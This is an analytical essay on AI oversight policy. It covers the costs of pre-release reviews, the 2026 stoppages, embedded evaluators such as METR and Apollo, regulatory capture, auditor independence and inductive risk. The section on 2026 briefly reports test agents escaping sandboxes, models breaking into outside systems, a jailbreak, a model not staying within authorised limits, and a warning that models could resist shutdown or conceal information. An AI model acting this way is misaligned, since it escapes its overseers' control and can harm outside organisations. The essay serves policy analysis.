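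Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019 for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They found that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect.

Most of the apps that left had few users, so losing them did less harm than it might seem. The fall in new apps probably matters more, because it is hard to tell beforehand which ones will succeed. If 1 new app in 1,000 becomes popular, and developers launch 100,000 fewer, the public loses 100 popular apps. The loss would be smaller if developers could predict success well, because they would mostly have dropped their weakest ideas. Janssen and colleagues used an economic model of the market to estimate that the law reduces users' benefit from apps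 by about a third in the long run.

The study can't completely isolate the law's effect. Google's store serves the whole world, so there was no large group of similar apps that the law left untouched, and Google changed its own rules for developers during the same period. Janssen and colleagues also did not estimate the value of the privacy that people gained, so although they can show that the law had a substantial cost, they can't show that it was a mistake.

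Other research supports the complaint about incumbents. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that just after the law took effect, websites used about 15% fewer outside technology firms for services such as advertising and traffic measurement. The market for these services also became more concentrated, and Google gained share. The number of firms per website had recovered by the end of 2018.

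The AI businesses most like app developers are the many small ones that build products on other companies' models. Broad rules for every use of AI could reduce their number in the same way. A rule that applies only to companies training frontier models would affect a handful of firms that already spend billions of dollars, so the evidence from apps is only a weak argument against it. Such a rule might still discourage a new company from trying to join them.

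### When is a review worth the wait?

A break-even calculation can compare these costs with the harm that a review might prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that a model would bring the public $2 billion of benefit a month and an agency takes three months to review it, so the public forgoes $6 billion. If the review might prevent an accident or attack that would cost $200 billion, its expected benefit exceeds the cost of the delay when it reduces the chance of that harm by more than 3 percentage points (6 ÷ 200).

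| Assumption | Cost of the review | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month review | $6 billion | 3 percentage points |
| One-month review | $2 billion | 1 point |
| Three-month review, but the older model gives three-quarters of the benefit | $1.5 billion | 0.75 points |
| Three-month review, but the harm would cost only $20 billion | $6 billion | 30 points |

The value of a review depends on how much it reduces the risk. If there is a 5% chance of the $200 billion harm and reviewers would catch half of the dangerous models, the review reduces the chance by 2.5 percentage points. That easily justifies a one-month review, but not a three-month one. If reviewers also mistakenly hold back one model in ten for another six months, the average cost of a three-month review rises by $1.2 billion, and the reduction needed to justify it rises to 3.6 points.

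The third row matters because a company's losses can be much larger than the public's. If customers spend the three months using a rival's model that is nearly as good, the company loses all of their business, but the customers lose only the difference in quality. A company's estimate of the losses from delay is therefore likely to be higher than the loss to society. It could be lower if the model would speed up research that benefits people who never pay for it, as Andreessen expects.

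The calculation treats a $200 billion loss as 200 times as bad as a $1 billion loss. People who buy insurance give large losses more weight than that, and so would a government that wanted to avoid a disaster it couldn't recover from. Someone could therefore accept every figure in the table and still want a review that doesn't break even.

### Trust, evidence and failures

Oversight might also speed up the use of AI if people trust independently checked products more. Kratsios's concession about trust gives this some support. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 70% said AI needed regulation and only 46% were willing to trust AI systems. But people may use a product without the regulation they say they want, as millions already do with chatbots. The argument is stronger for hospitals and banks, which could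 be liable for a failure and may prefer to wait until they know the rules.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reply differently in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They are AI researchers who value evidence, but argue that demanding a lot of it before making any rule favours delay, because the existing evidence is skewed. Companies hold much of it and choose what to disclose. Researchers can measure some harms, such as an error rate, far more easily than others, such as a gradual loss of public trust. And there are no data on a harm that has never happened. The tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more evidence partly to delay regulation, and Casper and colleagues see a risk of the same in AI.

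Some conclude that the first AI rules should produce evidence about its risks. For example, governments could require companies to document their models, report incidents and give outside researchers access. Companies would face compliance costs but little delay, so most of the evidence on drug approval doesn't count against such rules.

Huang took the opposite view at Chapel Hill, where he advised governments to "regulate practical and actual harm" and leave hypothetical harm alone, as Eastland reports. His advice protects companies from rules based on fears that turn out to be wrong. But a government that followed it strictly would have no rule ready for the first serious accident of a new kind, and without reporting requirements it might not learn about it. Casper and colleagues' argument is also limited, because missing evidence is a good reason to collect more but doesn't show that the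 danger is large, so it can't justify a ban by itself.

The third reply is that failures also stop work. In 2026 something often went wrong without a review, so a critic who compares a three-month review with no delay at all is leaving out the time lost to failures.

### The stoppages of 2026

On 12 June, days after Anthropic launched two models called Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered it to cut off access for foreigners without an export licence. The order applied both inside the United States and abroad, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) explains that the company blocked the models for everyone to be sure of complying.

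The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that Amazon had reportedly found in Fable 5. Anthropic complied with the order but disputed the security concerns, Montti (2026) reported the next day in *Government Order Shuts Down Fable 5 Despite Anthropic's Objections*. The Commerce Department first allowed about 100 American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, but neither side said what had changed in the models, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

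AI companies stopped some of their own work later that year. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes pausing part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its test agents escaped in July. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reported that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training again in late September. The same month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

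| Who stopped the work | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June | All access to two Anthropic models | 18 days |
| OpenAI, August | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside hacking tests and some riskier training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and other work with its most capable models | Until it had added safeguards |
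| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of one model | No new date |

The government's stoppage was about as long as the companies' shorter ones, but length is a crude comparison. The June order took away models that customers were already using, while most of the companies' pauses affected training and left existing products on sale. A company that pauses its own work can also choose when to do so and keep the rest of its work going. Anthropic had no such choice in June. Critics complained that the suspension gave Chinese developers time to catch up.

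The events of June are poor evidence of what a regulator would do, because no regulator was involved. The government, which opposes new AI agencies, used a trade law written for other purposes after the models were on sale, and published no standard that Anthropic could have met beforehand. This looks more like the centralised power Kratsios warned about than the work of an agency with written rules. The administration has since relied on voluntary tests before release. Also in June, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model to trusted partners. OpenAI complied but said that this kind of oversight "should not become the long-term default", NDTV Profit reports.

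A review before launch might have found the Fable 5 jailbreak before customers depended on the model, which might have made the repair less disruptive. This is a guess, because Anthropic had done its own testing and considered the flaw minor. A review of finished products would not have prevented the July escape, because OpenAI's agents broke out during a test. Preventing that would have required rules about how companies isolate models during testing. Such rules need not delay any release.

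## Can AI developers' own engineers be the judges?

The engineers who run a company's AI tests know the most about them. If AI safety is an engineering problem, as Huang says, that seems a good reason to let them judge whether the company isolates its models well enough during tests. However, they work for the company, and an unfavorable judgment would hurt it.

### What the engineers see first

A developer's engineers work with a model before anyone outside the company can use it. They know which data and rewards shaped its behaviour, and they see failures that never reach a customer.

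The developers' engineers also have the full record of what the model did in each test, which matters more now that models act as agents. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Kapoor explains that testers used to check only the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can make a major mistake and still book the right flight, and only someone who looks at every step will find it.

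Engineers can also act quickly. An engineer who sees a model misbehave in training may be able to stop the run the same afternoon, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own work. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* likens the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that government rules prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete.

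Developers can also afford to hire many of the world's relevant experts. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. That is at least $200 million a year each, twenty times what the US government gives its centre for testing AI ($10 million a year).

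Officials who ignored AI developers' own engineers would miss some of the best evidence. But the engineers' knowledge protects the public only if they report findings that are bad for their employer.

### What they stand to lose

In a 2023 Marketplace interview, *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators?*, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence compares relying on AI's builders to asking oil and gas companies to solve climate change. She accepts that AI companies want to prevent some harms, because people avoid harmful products. That gives engineers more reason to fix a chatbot that gives its users bad advice than to worry about a model that helps one customer attack a hospital.

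The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites press reports that Anthropic was preparing in October 2026 to raise more than $100 billion by selling shares to the public. The company had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade, and could not cancel about 80% of it. Spread evenly, that 80% comes to about $3.5 billion a month. An engineer who recommends a three-month pause in training is therefore asking the company to leave part of about $10 billion worth of computing idle.

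In its draft prospectus for the share sale, Anthropic still warned investors that its models could resist shutdown or conceal information. Investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk from them, so this warning may have more to do with the law than with the engineers' independence.

Engineers may also fear for their jobs. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. Such fear could silence people even if OpenAI's account is correct.

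Engineers' statements can still be useful evidence under this kind of pressure, but their reassurances carry less weight. If engineers with full access correctly identify 90% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones, and report honestly, their statement that a model is safe multiplies the odds that it is safe by 9 (0.9 / 0.1). If they instead keep quiet about half of the dangers they think they have found, they will call 95% of safe models safe but also 55% of dangerous ones, so their reassurance multiplies the odds by only 1.7. An honest outsider who knows less but is right three times in four would multiply them by 3.

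In this example, the engineers now warn about 45% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, so a warning still multiplies the odds of danger by 9. An official should therefore take an insider's warning very seriously but be much slower to accept an insider's reassurance.

This advice assumes that the pressure is always towards reassurance, which some critics dispute. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has described the AI companies' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors with costly rules, according to *Incumbent Advantage* on the commentary blog AI Central. His suspicion is more plausible for a general warning about the future of AI, which does a company little harm and might lead to rules that hurt its rivals, than for engineers' warnings that their own model isn't ready to sell.

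Engineers can also make honest mistakes about their own work. For example, in 2026, developers' AI agents got into other organisations' systems from test environments that were supposed to be sealed.

### Can companies capture a regulator with information?

A government could appoint independent officials to judge what the engineers tell them, but the officials might come to depend on the companies. Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves those it regulates instead of the public. It can happen without bribery, because officials who learn most of what they know about a technology from its makers may come to see its risks as the makers do.

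In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described what she called information capture, in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions by submitting so much complicated technical material that no one else can deal with it. AI developers may also influence the evidence earlier, because they control computing power and data that researchers need, and they fund academic work.

Capture is hard to prove. Carpenter, the political scientist who studied the FDA, has argued that a rule isn't evidence of capture just because it matches what one group wanted. The rule might also be good for the public.

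*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of information capture in public comments to US agencies. Before making a rule, an agency generally has to publish a draft, invite comments and consider them. The researchers found 40 dockets (files on a proposed rule or a request for information) that were closely related to AI and had led to some government response. The dockets came from ten federal agencies and contained 13,698 comments. After removing comments shorter than two pages, copies from mass campaigns and files without usable text, the researchers had 2,664 left.

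Tran and colleagues used a language model to extract the sources cited in each comment and checked its output against comments they had labelled by hand. About 82% of the citing sentences it identified were correct, and it found about 90% of all citing sentences. They then estimated how many sources each type of commenter would cite in a comment of the same length. A typical business comment cited about four. The table shows how other groups compared, with businesses set at 1.

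| Who commented | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2 (may be chance) |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 (may be chance) |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 (may be chance) | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Universities, government bodies and civil society organisations supplied far more research than businesses did. Trade associations and civil society organisations supplied the most legal sources. According to the paper's abstract, universities and government bodies also supplied more legal sources, but those differences are too uncertain to rely on.

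Tran and colleagues found that companies' comments to agencies contained less technical evidence than other people's, and that businesses relied mostly on websites. They concluded that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture, in which companies overwhelm agencies with technical evidence. The findings fit badly with the industry's own calls for policy based on evidence.

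Citing one's own work could be another route to capture, but businesses weren't the only commenters who did it. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made 55% of the self-citations, and those 38 included 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. The researchers treat that last result as a lead for further study.

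The study counts citations and does not measure influence. Many of the dockets have not produced a rule, so nobody can check whose evidence prevailed in them. Tran and colleagues also did not examine how commenters used each source or what was on the websites they cited. In earlier research on other subjects, some studies found that businesses have more influence on final rules than other commenters do. But a study of 854 federal rules found that when agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time.

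Two features of the method weaken the result as evidence against capture. Wagner's theory is about volume, and comparing comments of equal length removes any advantage companies gain by writing more. Citation counts also miss evidence that only a developer has. If a company tells an agency that its unpublished tests found no danger, the claim may have no footnote, and the agency may have no way to check it.

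Companies can also influence policy through lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress, where Tran and colleagues note that industry has an enormous advantage over other groups. Their study is a good reason to worry less about written comments, but it doesn't show that AI policy is free of capture.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An agency could check a developer's unpublished tests if someone it trusted could see them. That person could be an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside an AI company with access to its unreleased models. In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would let embedded evaluators in, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

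The companies then had to agree on terms. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people who said that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would pass secrets to their rivals. One measure under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work.

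Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. Developers have secrets worth protecting, but an evaluator may need the same information to judge how dangerous a model is.

On 15 October Anthropic announced the terms of its arrangement with METR, the organisation that measures time horizons. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

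These are strong terms, though excluding architecture could matter. Some designs might let a model do much of its reasoning in a form that people cannot read, and an evaluator would want to know that.

Anthropic is creating three levels of access for evaluators, and METR is the only organisation at the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest. It is reviewing what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons in a risk report, and it needs the company's permission to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

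On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. They will examine, for example, whether training gave models a reason to work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect a model that was planning to do so.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could discourage nervous employees from talking to Apollo, because a request for confirmation might alert managers that someone had talked.

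In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi praises the choice of evaluators and notes that no one forced OpenAI to invite them. But he argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise to give them the same access as an employee.

Evaluators also need money. Anthropic will pay Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by Accenture, directly for its work, and Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. On 18 September, a network of evaluators described on Transluce's *Governance* page published a letter, signed by more than 200 people, on the conditions for embedding evaluators. Anthropic has also discussed trials with nonprofits that would use their own funds. This arrangement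 removes one conflict of interest but limits the work to what donors will support.

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Bank inspectors, however, work for the regulator, so a bank that dislikes their questions cannot send them away, whereas the Associated Press points out that AI companies can limit their evaluators' access or stop using them.

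METR now works inside both companies, so it can compare them, but any blind spot in its methods will affect its reports on both.

### What happened to Meta's board

Embedded evaluation is too new to have much of a record, but Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users can post, has existed for more than six years. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on her experience as a member of that board to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. The title alludes to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song but couldn't free himself to steer towards them.

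The 20 members of Meta's Oversight Board judge the company's decisions against its own stated rules and international human rights law, as board member Kenji Yoshino explained to Lawfare. The outside standard matters because a company judged only by its own rules can pass by weakening them. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual cases, but it only has to respond to the board's policy recommendations.

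In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programmes and relax some of its rules on what people could post. It had not consulted its Oversight Board, whose co-chair called the changes a surprise, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*. The board, which could overrule Meta about a single post, thus had no say in the biggest change to the rules since the board's creation.

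Another weakness is that Meta is the only funder of the trust that pays for the board, according to Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI* reports that Meta's investment was dwindling by April 2026. The board wanted to work for other companies too, but Meta had so far declined to proceed. Just Security discusses a fund supported by the whole industry, which would prevent any one company from underfunding its own overseer. Such a fund would not help if all the companies wanted weaker oversight.

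Anthropic's nearest equivalent is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Directors appointed by the trust now form a majority of Anthropic's board. But in Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*, two of Nossel's fellow Oversight Board members object that the agreement governing the trust is secret. Its trustees serve for only one year at a time, and shareholders can override it through powers that few people understand. Outsiders have little evidence of whether the trust works well.

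Social media rulings are an imperfect guide to AI, because anyone can look at a post and form a view of the board's ruling, but few people could check a report on a model's training. An AI company can therefore more easily ignore an unwelcome finding without embarrassment, unless the evaluator can publish the evidence.

### The accord and the standards body

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a one-page document at the White House. Under the document, each company should control the risks of its own models and have an internal team check those controls. Each should also find an independent outside auditor and have a board committee receive the auditor's reports and make sure the problems get fixed, as Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* explains.

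The principle that managers should not be the only people who judge whether their controls work is familiar from banking and other industries. But the accord is voluntary. National Law Review notes that it names no auditors and gives no agency the job of supervising them. Each company can choose and replace its auditor, and doesn't have to publish the reports. The audits therefore mainly inform directors, who have a legal duty to their company.

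Trump called the accord "morally binding". Senator Elizabeth Warren calls self-regulation "a recipe for disaster" in Common Dreams' "As Dangerous As It Is Absurd" (2026).

AI Central makes the more specific complaint that turning the accord into law would be a form of regulatory capture. The accord says it "may make sense to codify" the measures later, and every company that signed already has safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If Congress did codify them, the largest companies would have written rules they already satisfied, while smaller rivals would have to start from nothing. But Congress hasn't done this, and companies don't always try to escape stricter rules. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June Amodei called for compulsory tests by qualified outsiders, with a government agency able to block or withdraw dangerous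 models.

The administration also worries about bias among the evaluators. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that officials distrusted many of them because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI down. Goldman would count such sympathies, like a salary from OpenAI, as evidence about an expert. But the fear of bias is a reason to publish the evaluators' methods and raw results, not to let the companies choose.

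Hassabis's proposed standards body could take some of the choice away from individual companies. He has stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to work on such questions, and he and his team want the body to be a partnership between government and industry, according to Ramos. Nobody has settled who would appoint its evaluators or whether it would publish their findings. It is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which gets its money from the firms it oversees. But brokers who deal with the public must belong to that authority, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI standards body with the same funding but without mandatory membership or federal supervision would depend on its members' goodwill.

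Ramos also raises a legal problem. If rival companies agree to hold back their models, they may break competition laws against conspiring to restrict supply. So even an industry-run body may need the government's permission to do its job.

### Auditors that the state would choose

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, so that the companies will keep working with them. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes how the state might respond. In September Governor Gavin Newsom brought forward laws to create a register of AI auditors and set standards for them. In November a panel he had appointed recommended that California go further and license auditors, with the power to revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or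 technical skill. The panel also suggested that state officials, instead of the companies, might assign auditors to evaluations.

The panel had four members, including Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and two professors who study how to govern technology. Its task was to design a system for other people to judge models, and it did not try to judge any itself. Experience building frontier models matters less for designing such a system.

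An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence that the choice of auditor matters. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran the experiment and published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

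The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that assignment alone would be enough. Also, an inspector can measure smoke against a fixed limit, but researchers still disagree about how to test whether a model would deceive its developers. Repeating an audit would help much less if both auditors used the same unreliable test.

State assignment would also bring back the novice's problem of choosing between experts. California would need staff who could tell a skilled evaluator from one who only seems skilled, and only a few small organisations have much experience in the field. If only three evaluators are competent to examine a model and all three already work for its developer, assigning one at random achieves little.

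Companies would presumably still pay the auditors, because the panel proposes a surcharge on audit fees to fund public computing power for researchers. These are only recommendations so far, and the legislature, which returns on 7 December, would have to decide how much of each audit the public could read. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on two other proposals, for fuller reporting of incidents and for a power to shut down dangerous systems.

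### The government's own testers

A government can employ its own testers instead of using private auditors. The US testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department. AI companies neither fund it nor choose its staff, which in theory makes it the most independent of these arrangements, but the Associated Press found it in a poor state in November 2026.

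The centre's budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A new director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute was filling in as acting director. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

More recently, according to two anonymous former officials, the administration asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will soften or bury results that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre stopped publishing before this arrangement began, so the arrangement cannot explain why it stopped. But it makes the lack of publications more worrying,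 because outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has altered unpublished findings.

The centre's work may be growing faster than its staff can handle. Ramos cites an executive order by Trump that calls on frontier companies to give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. She argues that judging a model that quickly would take massive public expertise. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company that wants lenient treatment might prefer a weak tester, so the request is mild evidence that OpenAI sees some value in a competent one.

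### Who holds the evaluator's contract?

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who can end the work | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | The company | The company pays some; some nonprofits may use their own funds | The company | The public, after redactions; at Anthropic's lowest level, only if the company approves |
| White House accord | The company | Unspecified; probably the company | The company | A committee of the company's board |
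| Hassabis's standards body | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| California panel's proposals | Possibly the state | Companies, through fees | The state could revoke a licence | For lawmakers to decide |
| US testing centre | The government | Taxpayers | The administration | Officials; it has stopped publishing |

Companies can most easily dismiss the evaluators who have the best access, while the testers beyond their control have little money and no permanent leader. Legislation could give evaluators both access and protection from dismissal. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill backed by OpenAI, would place outside evaluators in the leading companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). If the law also prevented companies from choosing or removing these evaluators, they would be much closer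 to bank inspectors.

Even a secure evaluator can only report what they find. Miranda Bogen, who led work on responsible AI at Meta and now works for the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", and cites the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation. In a paper, she and her co-authors also warn that industry proposals mostly target catastrophes, so evaluators who follow them may overlook harm to civil rights.

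Amodei's proposed agency and California's proposed shutdown power would each give a public body the power to act on a report. In the EU, the Scientific Panel can already alert the Commission, which has the power to act. METR could publish a finding that an Anthropic model was too dangerous to train further, but the terms of its access would not require Anthropic to stop.

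## Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

Even if METR published a finding that an Anthropic model was dangerous and every expert accepted it, somebody would still have to decide whether the model's benefits justified the danger. Collins and Evans would leave that decision to the political phase, but philosophers disagree about how far scientists can keep values out of the technical phase.

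### Questions that science cannot answer

In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the term "trans-science" for questions that people ask of science but that science cannot answer. Some are factual questions that are impractical to study. He wrote that researchers would need about 8 billion mice to test whether a very low dose of radiation raises the animals' mutation rate by half a percent. They might have to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years to measure the chance of a very rare reactor accident. Other trans-scientific questions are about values, such as which research a country should fund.

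Forecasts of an AI catastrophe resemble forecasts of a reactor accident, Weinberg's example. Evidence can improve them a little, so it is worth collecting even though nobody can settle the matter. Who may impose a risk on whom is a trans-scientific question about values. Weinberg thought scientists had a duty to tell the public where science ends and trans-science begins.

### Does accepting a result involve values?

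The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements as part of their scientific work. Their job includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses, but evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. If wrongly calling an AI model safe is 99 times as bad as wrongly calling it dangerous, an evaluator should call it safe only when she is more than 99% sure that it is.

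Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and let other people apply their own values. This is useful because one result often bears on several decisions. A hospital and a video game studio can use the same estimate of how often a model fails but set very different limits.

Suppose evaluators simulate a year of attacks on a hospital network 1,000 times. In 20 of the simulations, attackers using a new model shut the network down, so the evaluators report a 2% chance of such an attack. Everyone accepts this estimate and agrees that the attack would kill about 300 people and that the model would produce $100 million in benefits that year.

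Anna counts each death as a loss of $10 million, so the attack would cost $3 billion. That gives an expected loss of $60 million, so she favours release. Ben thinks deaths should count four times as much when the victims never agreed to the risk, which raises the expected loss to $240 million, so he opposes release. Better evidence would end their disagreement only if it moved the estimated probability of the attack below about 0.8%, where Ben would accept the release, or above about 3.3%, where Anna would reject it.

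Jeffrey's division of labour works well here if the evaluators can produce the 2% without making value judgements of their own. Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of confidence in something is different from accepting a hypothesis about one's confidence.

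Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in 2000 by looking at how scientists produce their figures. She wrote about inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim. Because of this risk, the proof a claim requires depends on how bad each kind of error would be. One of her cases was research on whether dioxins cause cancer. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which showed cancer. Calling a doubtful slide cancerous could lead to needless regulation, while calling it healthy could leave people exposed to a poison. Scientists make many such choices before they have any probability to report.

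The hospital test could contain similar choices. Suppose that in another 20 simulations the attackers got into the network, but it was unclear whether they could have shut it down. If the evaluators count these as successes, the estimate doubles to 4% and Anna's expected loss rises to $120 million. She would then oppose the release too, because of how the evaluators classified the unclear cases.

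They could instead report that 2% of the simulations were clear successes and another 2% were doubtful. The philosopher Gregor Betz has defended this kind of hedging as a way to keep values out of science. It works well for one important choice, but a test of an AI model may involve hundreds of small ones, and no official could weigh them all. Officials could help by telling evaluators in advance which mistake worries them more. Douglas doesn't think evaluators may report whatever result they prefer. In her later work, she argues that values can help determine how much evidence is enough but cannot themselves count as evidence.

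### When should an adviser recommend something?

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes four roles that scientists can play in policy.

| Role | What the adviser does | Example in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Does research without regard to its use | Publishes a paper on how models find software flaws |
| Science arbiter | Answers factual questions from officials | Reports the 2% estimate |
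| Issue advocate | Argues for one option | Urges the government to block the release |
| Honest broker | Sets out the options and their consequences | Points out that the company could sell only to vetted security firms |

An honest broker can sometimes find an option that people with different values all prefer. Suppose selling only to vetted firms would bring $60 million of benefit and cut the chance of an attack to 0.2%. Anna would expect a net gain of $54 million, compared with $40 million from full release. Ben would expect a net gain of $36 million instead of a loss of $140 million. A science arbiter might never have mentioned this option if officials had asked only about full release.

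The right role for an adviser depends on how much people disagree about values and how uncertain the facts are. Pielke imagines people in a building as a tornado approaches. They all want to live, so once someone tells them where it is heading, they know what to do. In a dispute over abortion, no scientific finding would bring the sides together. Pure scientists and arbiters are enough for problems like the tornado. For problems like abortion, or when the facts are very uncertain, he thinks a scientist who engages with policy has to choose between advocacy and honest brokering.

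He considers both legitimate, but objects to scientists who argue for a policy while claiming to report only the science. He also thinks an honest broker usually has to be a committee, because one person can rarely present every option fairly.

Deciding how fast to develop AI is more like deciding abortion policy than responding to a tornado, because people disagree about both the danger and what they would give up to avoid it. An official panel should therefore widen the range of policy options, since the governments that rely on it have different values. An individual engineer who believes that releasing an AI system will kill people has good reason to argue against the release publicly, as long as she separates her estimate of the risk from her view of how much risk is acceptable.

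Tran and colleagues used two of Pielke's roles to interpret the public comments they studied. In their reading, issue advocates cite evidence that narrows a regulator's choices, and honest brokers cite evidence that represents diverse views. But the number of citations doesn't show whether someone is an honest broker, since a person could cite sixty articles to support one option.
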